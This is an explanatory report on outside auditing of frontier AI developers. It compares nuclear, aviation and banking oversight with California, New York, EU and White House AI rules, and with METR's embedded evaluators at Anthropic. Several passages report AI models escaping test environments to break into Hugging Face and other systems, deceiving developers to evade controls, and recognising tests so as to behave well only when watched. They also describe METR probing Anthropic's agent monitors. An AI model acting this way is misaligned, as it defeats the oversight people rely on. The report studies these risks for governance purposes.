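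Suppose, for example, that an accident anywhere would cost a careful operator $1 billion. Its own plants have a 0.1% chance of an accident each year, and a careless rival's have a 1% chance. The careful operator loses an average of $1 million a year from its own risk and $10 million from the rival's. Halving the rival's risk would save it $5 million a year, ten times as much as halving its own, so it has good reason to lend the rival its best engineers.

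Shared legal liability can't fully explain why INPO exists, though. In 1979, well before that liability became large, an operator could owe at most $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident. Insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, which was too little to trigger even that. The accident still hurt other companies, because the NRC stopped licensing new plants for about a year and ordered expensive changes at existing ones, and the public turned against nuclear power.

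Peer pressure has also depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. The shutdown had given the board much more reason to listen to INPO, because the plant was no longer earning money.

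Internal and external checkers can miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it. The NRC had considered ordering an earlier shutdown to inspect for cracks but let the plant run a few weeks longer. Its inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced that decision, even though the NRC had no profit to protect and no duty to promote nuclear power.

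The NRC now plans to cut its inspections, which Nieh justifies partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But that culture developed under a regulator that inspected a lot, and new companies may not share it. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early for the company to commit fully. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers question any cost that doesn't add to their profits.

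The oil industry has considered copying INPO. Claims Journal (2010) reported that after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill said a similar body might be useful in addition to strong federal regulation. The commission wanted any such body to be independent of the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute. In 2011, the institute set up a safety centre within its own organisation.

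### Supervisors with desks inside the bank

Government supervisors work full-time on the premises of the largest American banks. They read internal reports, attend meetings and can ask for almost any document. They are the closest existing parallel to embedded evaluators at an AI company, except that they work for agencies with legal power over the bank.

Bank supervisors didn't stop banks from taking the risks that led to the 2008 crisis. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the US central bank that supervises many of the largest banks, asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) describes what he learned. Examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting their superiors. Managers looked for consensus, and layers of review weakened findings. Several people told Beim that supervisors had shown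 banks "excessive deference", and one supervisor called it regulatory capture.

Beim's team also found that examiners inside the banks relied on good relationships with bankers to do their work, and often believed that a "non-confrontational style" would help, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. An examiner who needs documents every day will get them faster from bankers on friendly terms. But an examiner who avoids conflict to protect that access will find it hard to act on what the documents reveal.

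The Federal Reserve later listed further lessons from the crisis. Supervisors had drifted towards reviewing a bank's procedures for managing risk instead of the risk itself. They had compared banks with one another, which is little use when all are taking the same risk. They had also paid too little attention to unlikely but severe events. The two reviews that reached these conclusions circulated mostly inside the Federal Reserve, and neither was formally finished.

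### When banks calculate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital. International rules introduced in the 1990s and 2000s let large banks use their own models to calculate some of these risks, if supervisors approve. Banks know their borrowers better than officials do, but they also save money when a model shows less risk, because they then need less capital.

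Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that moved their loans to these models at different times. The banks' models predicted fewer defaults than occurred, and the banks with the most to gain understated risk the most. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, so they probably knew the loans were risky.

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase introduced a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of one of its trading units. The unit then lost about $6 billion that year. Dozens of federal examiners worked inside the bank, but a Senate investigation found that the bank had stopped sending them some of the unit's regular reports and that the examiners took months to ask for the missing reports.

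Regulators still let banks use the models, but in 2017 they agreed internationally that a bank's total capital requirement can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. This limits the damage if a bank deliberately understates its risks in a model, without anyone having to prove that it did.

### Thirty-one open warnings

Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 is well documented because the Federal Reserve published many of its own confidential supervisory records, though the bank wasn't one of the very largest. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It held many long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and many of its depositors had more money in the bank than government insurance covered. On 9 March, depositors withdrew over $40 billion. Managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and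 California's regulator closed the bank.

The supervisors had noticed a good deal. From 2019 they issued 54 findings that told the bank to fix something, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve. That was triple the average at similar banks, the Federal Reserve (2023) said when it announced its review. The same review, summarised in the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, gives the history of the interest rate problem:

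- Examiners noted weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding about them.
- They issued one in November 2022 and planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk.
- The bank failed before they had finished lowering it.

Silicon Valley Bank had changed its own assumptions so that its measured risk fell, though its underlying risk did not. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) adds that, despite the known weaknesses, supervisors didn't lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022. A memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action meant to make the bank improve, was still unfinished when the bank collapsed, according to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports*.

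People still disagree about why the supervisors were so slow. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, partly blamed looser rules from 2019 and a policy change that required supervisors to have more proof before they acted. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that this explanation was wrong, and that supervisors had focused on processes when they should have focused on material risks.

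In September 2026, Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, announced the first findings of another review in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026). The consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences, which conducted the review, blamed a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and spread-out decision-making, not deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Risk aversion here means fear of making a wrong decision, which led supervisors to leave a risky bank alone.

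Both reviews came from parties with a stake in the findings. Barr was examining his own institution and blamed a policy he hadn't made. Bowman had voted for the 2019 changes. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned the consulting firm's apparent ties to the official who designed those changes. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the early findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so they may add little new evidence.

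But these rival accounts agree that supervisors had seen serious problems and did too little about them, which is the point that matters most for AI. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reports Bowman's statement that they knew of the major problems at least nine months before the failure. More access wouldn't have helped much, because the supervisors already had most of the evidence they needed. In October the Federal Reserve announced it would reorganise supervision into five regions under one leader, according to Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. That could speed up decisions. The Federal Reserve also plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply, which could leave the next fast-growing bank under light supervision for longer.

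### Nine industries and a three-step test

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, to find a general rule about who should do the checking. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each one, they recorded who writes the tests, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

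Stein and colleagues also rated each field as high, medium or low on seven factors. They used rough proxies, such as the UK government's register of national risks for how much harm outsiders could suffer, and auditors' salaries for how rare their skills were. Public bodies did more of the checking where the potential harm was large and uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the evidence was sensitive, a combination they call criticality. Public bodies also did more where a few companies dominated the market, probably because there were fewer audits to do.

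They turned this pattern into three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is critical, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor that best fits those two answers.

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in testing for critical risks when the tests require access to a model's inner workings or to sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests that require only the model's answers. The company would be involved throughout because outsiders need its help to collect evidence.

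This is a sensible division of work, but the nine cases can't show that it is safe. Stein and colleagues say they didn't measure how well any of the regimes works. They describe what governments do and assume that a good fit between the auditor and the task leads to good results. But a regulator can be formally responsible for every step and still see very little. Aviation ranks second for public involvement in their comparison, yet Boeing's own employees approved much of the MAX.

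The rating for AI was also uncertain. On a scale from 1 to 3, the other fields' averages ranged from 1.43 for accounting and radio devices to 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity. AI's could fall between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on how dangerous it turned out to be. In 2024 a reader could therefore have used the same test to support either a light private regime or one stricter than any of the nine.

### How many public staff would AI need?

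Stein and colleagues estimated staffing by counting the public employees who do audit work in each field and dividing by the size of the industry. They then scaled the result to American generative AI, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

| Field | Public staff doing audit work | Equivalent for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
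| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices, accounting | Under 30 each | Under 30 each |

They concluded that a country like the United States would need hundreds of people if AI remained as critical and concentrated as it then appeared. They called the figures rough first estimates, and some have weaknesses that are easy to miss. The nuclear figure is so high because they divided about 40 people by what plants spend on cybersecurity rather than what they earn. The accounting figure counts staff at the main financial regulator but leaves out the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and employed roughly 900 people.

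Stein and colleagues also asked 11 specialists how much work it takes to audit one model. A governance review might need one to three people for a few weeks. Within one to three years, testing by experts in weapons or cyberattacks could need 10 to 100 people for a month if the risks were high. At the upper end, testing a single model would occupy a large part of a government institute's staff.

These estimates date from the first half of 2024, and AI has grown a lot since. Scaling them up by revenue would be a mistake, as Stein and colleagues warn. At aviation's ratio, an industry with $100 billion in revenue would need 2,400 to 3,600 public staff, but four times the sales doesn't mean four times as many models to test. The number of developers, releases and dangerous abilities is a better guide to staffing.

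### What AI can't copy

Unlike Boeing's authorised representatives, INPO's reviewers return to a different company after the visit, so the managers they have criticised can't hold back their promotion. Their own employer also benefits if the plant improves. Internal auditors in the three lines model report to the board to limit managers' influence over them, but they still work for the company they check.

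Bank supervisors had more independence than either group and had legal power, but they often failed to use that power. The more successful arrangements set the consequences of a finding in advance. Other chief executives learn of a plant's low INPO grade, which can also raise the plant's insurance bill. The capital floor applies whether or not a supervisor feels confident enough to challenge a bank's model. At Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, supervisors had to gather more evidence and reach agreement again before each stronger step.

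None of this proves that INPO is the best model. Camacho mentions a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns, but American nuclear plants also got a tougher regulator and better training after Three Mile Island. Nuclear companies also found it unusually easy to cooperate. In a set of slides, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists the reasons: a single accident had transformed the industry, the utilities mostly served separate regions and competed little, their technology was essentially identical, and they had no trade secrets to protect. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, and no law makes one of them pay for another's disaster.

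AI also changes much faster. Boeing spent about five years getting the MAX certified, and airlines expected to fly it for decades. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than six months of 2026. A team that visited every two years would miss several generations of models. Visits like INPO's could still be useful, because they examine how a company trains its staff and responds to problems, which changes more slowly than its products. A check on the model itself would have to be much quicker, or continuous.

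Risk is harder to measure in AI than in aviation. Aircraft engineers have to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which usually means less than one chance in a billion per hour of flight. They can test parts until they break and add up the failure rates. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the chance that an AI model will help someone make a pathogen. Even in established industries, such figures can be unreliable. Boeing's depended on a guess about how quickly pilots would react, and banks' models looked precise but understated the risk. If regulators set a numerical target for AI too early, developers might learn to meet it without making their models safer.

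The other industries also have a long record of accidents to learn from. The FAA could estimate 15 future crashes because it knew how often sensors fail and how many hours the fleet would fly. AI has had incidents but no disaster on that scale, and the absence of one is weak evidence of safety when there have been few chances for it to happen. If 20 major releases pass without a disaster, the chance of a disaster per release could still be as high as 14%, by the usual 95% standard. Ruling out a chance above 1% would take about 300 releases without a disaster, and the models would be very different by then.

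Near misses are much more common than disasters, so an industry can learn from them sooner. INPO collects reports of equipment faults and operators' mistakes from plants around the world and sends the lessons to its members. An AI company in a similar scheme would have to tell its competitors, and perhaps a regulator, about dangerous behaviour that had harmed nobody and that it could otherwise have kept secret.

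## What outside checks do laws and pledges now require of AI companies?

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. Most incidents on the law's list count only once people have been hurt, but the law also covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

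This wording may not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was injured, and the law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI might have had to report the break-in only if the models had also deceived the company.

Officials learn from incident reports what has already gone wrong. Neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to examine a model before release. Europe's code of practice requires this of companies that sign it. The White House accord of September 2026 includes a promise of outside audits but does not specify when they would happen.

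### California: publish a plan and follow it

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold, how it protects its models from theft and how it oversees this work internally.

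The framework must also describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards. A company could probably comply by writing that it consults outsiders when it sees fit. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it could truthfully report that none were.

The law's strongest feature is that it makes companies' own safety frameworks enforceable, which they weren't when companies first wrote them. The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version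 and a justification within 30 days.

Roughly every three months, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house. The public doesn't see these summaries. They partly address the concern that the most dangerous systems may never go on sale. But the office mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and SB 53 doesn't let it inspect a model or stop a release.

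Employees may therefore be the state's best source of information about a breach. The law protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

California's legislature has twice considered requiring outside audits. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required one every year. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have done the same from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the bill.

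### New York's stricter draft

New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored, doesn't bind anyone until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. They will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

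The act also creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will publish yearly reports and may build expertise that a general emergency agency lacks.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law in that it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have considered whether a release was too dangerous, whereas the final law mostly lets it consider whether the company published its rules, followed them and told the truth.

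The status of Illinois's SB 315, another state measure on frontier AI, is unconfirmed, so the comparison below leaves it out.

### Europe can ask for the model itself

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

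The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, can now take several steps against a developer:

- It can demand documents and information.
- If those don't settle whether the company is complying, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and even its source code.
- The Commission can require the company to fix a problem, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market.
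- It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also impose a fine for refusing access.

Neither American state gives its officials comparable powers, but Europe doesn't require approval before release either. A developer can start selling a model once it judges that it has met its duties. The AI Office needs a reason to step in, and customers may already be using the model by the time it finds one.

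### When a signatory can skip outside evaluation

The requirement for outside testing comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The AI Act itself doesn't say that an outsider must test every model. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a developer an accepted way to show that it is obeying the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

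With two exceptions, signatories to the code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Under the code, evaluators need adequate access, information, time and resources, with at least 20 working days suggested for most evaluations.

The first category covers a model that is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. The developer has to support this with evidence, such as benchmark scores that are no higher and no new ways for the model to cause harm. This saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates. But the developer makes the comparison first, and a model could be wrongly placed in this category if the developer's tests miss a new ability.

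A developer can also go without outside evaluation if it looks early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The code includes an example of a proper search, a public call open for 20 working days. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. Few people can do this work, so some good-faith searches will fail. But a search could also fail because the developer offered poor access or an impossible deadline, so the AI Office would need to look at the terms of the offer as well as the result.

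The developer sends the evaluators' reports to the AI Office with its own report on the model. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain why. The public may see only a summary. After release, unless the model falls under the first exception, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including its visible reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. This is far more than the black-box access most outside evaluators have had. Signatories also promise not to take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules.

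The code also asks signatories to divide responsibility inside the company. Some managers own the risks, others support and monitor them, and someone such as a head of internal audit gives assurance to the board. This closely follows the three lines model.

### The White House accord

The newest agreement is American and has no legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a short document that Trump published as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, point out that "super intelligence" here means AI. Trump ordered the government to replace the older term the same day, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced.

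webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the document's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models, did not sign.

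The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the accord's wording.

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
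2. **An internal team.** The company empowers staff to ensure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **Outside assessment.** The company partners with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", which assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external checkers. It also ensures that the company fixes what they find.

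The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, but said they were committed to the layers either way.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the line about hacking to recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own.

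### A familiar design

Most of the accord resembles how banks already organize auditing. Its internal team does roughly what the three lines model assigns to internal audit, and can report to a board committee above management. The outside auditor resembles the fourth line that some writers on banking have proposed.

The accord separates these roles less strictly than the three lines model does. It puts building the controls and challenging them in the same layer, so it doesn't require a separate risk team to question the people who build the product. It also doesn't require the internal team to be independent of the staff it checks. That team has to find problems and ensure that they are fixed. Internal auditors normally leave the fixing to management, because people who helped design a remedy may be slow to admit that it has failed.

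Even so, most signatories would have to make real changes to carry out the accord. In the SaferAI ratings, OpenAI scored well above Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI on board risk committees, and all five scored poorly on internal audit. SB 53 requires a company only to describe its internal governance, so the accord goes further than the law on this point.

Under the accord, the outside auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, not whether they are strict enough or whether the model is safe to release. Controls can work as intended and still be too weak to contain the model. An auditor who reported before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI's monitoring worked as designed might have been right, because OpenAI had chosen not to monitor some of the runs in which models could use tools.

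The accord also leaves out most of the rules that decide whether an audit can be trusted. The company finds its own auditor and presumably pays it. The accord doesn't specify what the auditor may see, how independent it must be or what standards it should apply, beyond those the companies will write together. The reports go to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require the company to show them to the public or the government. It says the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but it offers them no evidence for that confidence.

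### Morally binding

The accord has no deadlines, so a company that appoints its first auditor in 2029 wouldn't have broken it. Outsiders also can't use it to stop a release. The auditor reports to a committee that is supposed to see that problems are fixed, but the accord doesn't require the company to hold the model back until they are.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, and that safety advocates distinguish a moral obligation from an enforceable one.

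A broken pledge could still cause legal trouble. If a company wrote the four layers into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general could sue it for not following them. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could sue if it misled them about its audits. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a false public promise about safety as a deceptive business practice. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors using AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the commission.

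The text is at least public. Earlier that month, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates had asked Trump to publish the framework for government reviews under his June executive order.

### The instruments compared

| | Must an outsider check? | What may the outsider see? | Who receives the results? | What follows from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, but the company must describe how it uses third parties | Whatever the company allows | The public; the Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports and summaries on in-house use | Up to $1 million per violation |
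| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Whatever the company allows | The public; the state gets incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Only if the AI Office decides to evaluate a model | Documents, the model and, if needed, source code | The AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, restrictions or withdrawal |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with two exceptions | Enough for a proper evaluation | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | No separate penalty, but the company loses an easy way to show it obeys the Act |
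| White House accord | Yes, but only whether controls work as intended | Not stated | A committee of the company's board | Nothing stated |

The fines can be smaller than what a company saves by breaking the rules. In the earlier example, a delay costs a developer $2 billion. If the company broke its framework to avoid that delay, California's maximum penalty for one violation would be $1 million. In Europe, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, but it would still come out $500 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. The power to take a model off the market matters more, because using it would end the sales that made breaking the rules worthwhile.

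### Why start with disclosure or pledges?

Trump argues that companies should police themselves because outsiders can't easily do it. Duball quotes him as saying it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". He is partly right, since developers hold most of the evidence and few outsiders have the skills to assess it. But that is at least as good a reason to give outsiders better access as to leave companies alone, and the accord calls for outside auditors.

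A better argument for pledges is that six companies can revise a one-page document at their next meeting, while a law that names particular tests might be out of date before it takes effect. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said technical change had "rendered obsolete" the principles that a congressional task force had worked out earlier, and that agreement on new ones was elusive. Europe addresses this problem by putting general duties in the Act and the details in a code that is easier to change.

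Disclosure laws can also make stricter laws easier to write. Standards for auditing frontier AI barely exist, so a legislature that required audits today would struggle to define what a company must do to pass. If developers first publish their methods and report incidents, lawmakers can see which practices work and write those into law. The experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 made a similar case for transparency, though they also considered outside assessment important.

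Some of the accord's signatories defend it as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and Amodei used the same words, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

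### Why critics want more

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. He says the race is driving unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. Neither disclosure nor a pledge does much about this externality. A company may still profit from a risky decision that it describes honestly.

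The accord could ease competitive pressure because six rival companies made the same promise on the same day, but only if each can tell whether the others are keeping it. Without deadlines or published audits, a company that delays a model to satisfy its auditor can't know whether its rivals have even hired one.

Critics gained a good example on the day of the signing, when the New York Times reported, citing company emails, that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball, the executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks. If that is right, the first two layers already existed in some form and failed because managers could overrule them. The accord's board committee might have helped, but only if the warnings had reached it and its members had been willing to delay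 the tests.

Some of the distrust is political. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Brockman then signed an accord under which the government imposes no new duties on his company. This doesn't prove the donation bought those terms, particularly as Trump opposed new AI rules anyway and Anthropic, which he has treated as an opponent, got the same terms.

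In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken about ten days before the accord was signed, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump said after the meeting that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but he didn't say who would sit on it or what it could do.

A class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in could test the view of critics who prefer liability to inspection. The suit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer fraud law. A large award would give every developer a financial reason to monitor its tests more closely, whatever it has pledged. But lawsuits work best when the victim is known and the company can afford to pay for the damage, and the disasters that worry Pascal and other critics may meet neither condition.

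## What have outside evaluators achieved inside AI companies?

By mid-October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had Anthropic laptops, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to the company's internal tools. They still worked for METR and could publish what they found. Dario Amodei had promised such an arrangement in September, shortly before the White House accord, under which every signatory was asked to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

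METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so there is a short record to judge it by. It has found weaknesses and published them. But Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's most detailed assessment so far before it was published.

### Why test more than the finished model?

Outside evaluators usually get a model after training, shortly before its release. Developers use new models in-house first, so a model can do harm before customers have access to it. OpenAI, for example, hadn't released the models that broke into Hugging Face. In a January 2025 post in its *Updates*, METR argues that testing models before release is not an adequate way to manage risk.

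METR responded by assessing whole companies as well as single models. Its progress report (METR, 2025) described a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each developer and combine the results for the whole industry. METR ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company without its knowledge or permission.

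The danger from an in-house model depends partly on the company's procedures, such as which of the model's actions are monitored and who responds to an alarm. An evaluator who only exchanges messages with the model learns nothing about these procedures. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

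Some models also recognise when they are being tested, a problem METR (2026) raised in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. An evaluator who ran 200 tests would have an 82% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with 13% if the model couldn't recognise tests. Records of the model's real work inside the company are less affected by this problem, but outsiders need the company's permission to read them.

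Reading a company's private report is of limited help because the reviewer still depends on what the company put in it. The first such review, by METR (2025), considered test results, an alignment audit, trials with deliberately flawed models and the behaviour of models already in use. Most of this evidence came from Anthropic. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods wouldn't hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

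### Laptops, desks and a right to publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains why the company gives METR internal access. Anthropic can't publish all its evidence about safety, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to see the unpublished evidence and report their conclusions. METR's team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

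Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports but can make METR remove information in set categories. These include customer data, legally privileged material and information about the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may publicly describe the removals and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. Anthropic decides what falls within the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

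Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks, though METR has no legal power over the company.

Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture's staff will look for flaws in models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

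*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. As a customer, it has good reason to want hidden flaws found, but it also sells advice on using AI and may not want to tell its clients that the tools it uses are unsafe. METR's position looks better given the evidence from Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors, because METR takes no cash from developers.

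Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference on the day of the METR announcement that evaluators also need expertise suited to the systems they assess. She said inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Testing a model alone can also mislead, because a weaker model with better surrounding software may outperform a stronger one. Embedded evaluators should be able to test the model and its software together, though Solaiman noted this is still expensive.

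### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report five days after the announcement, but had agreed to do it under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

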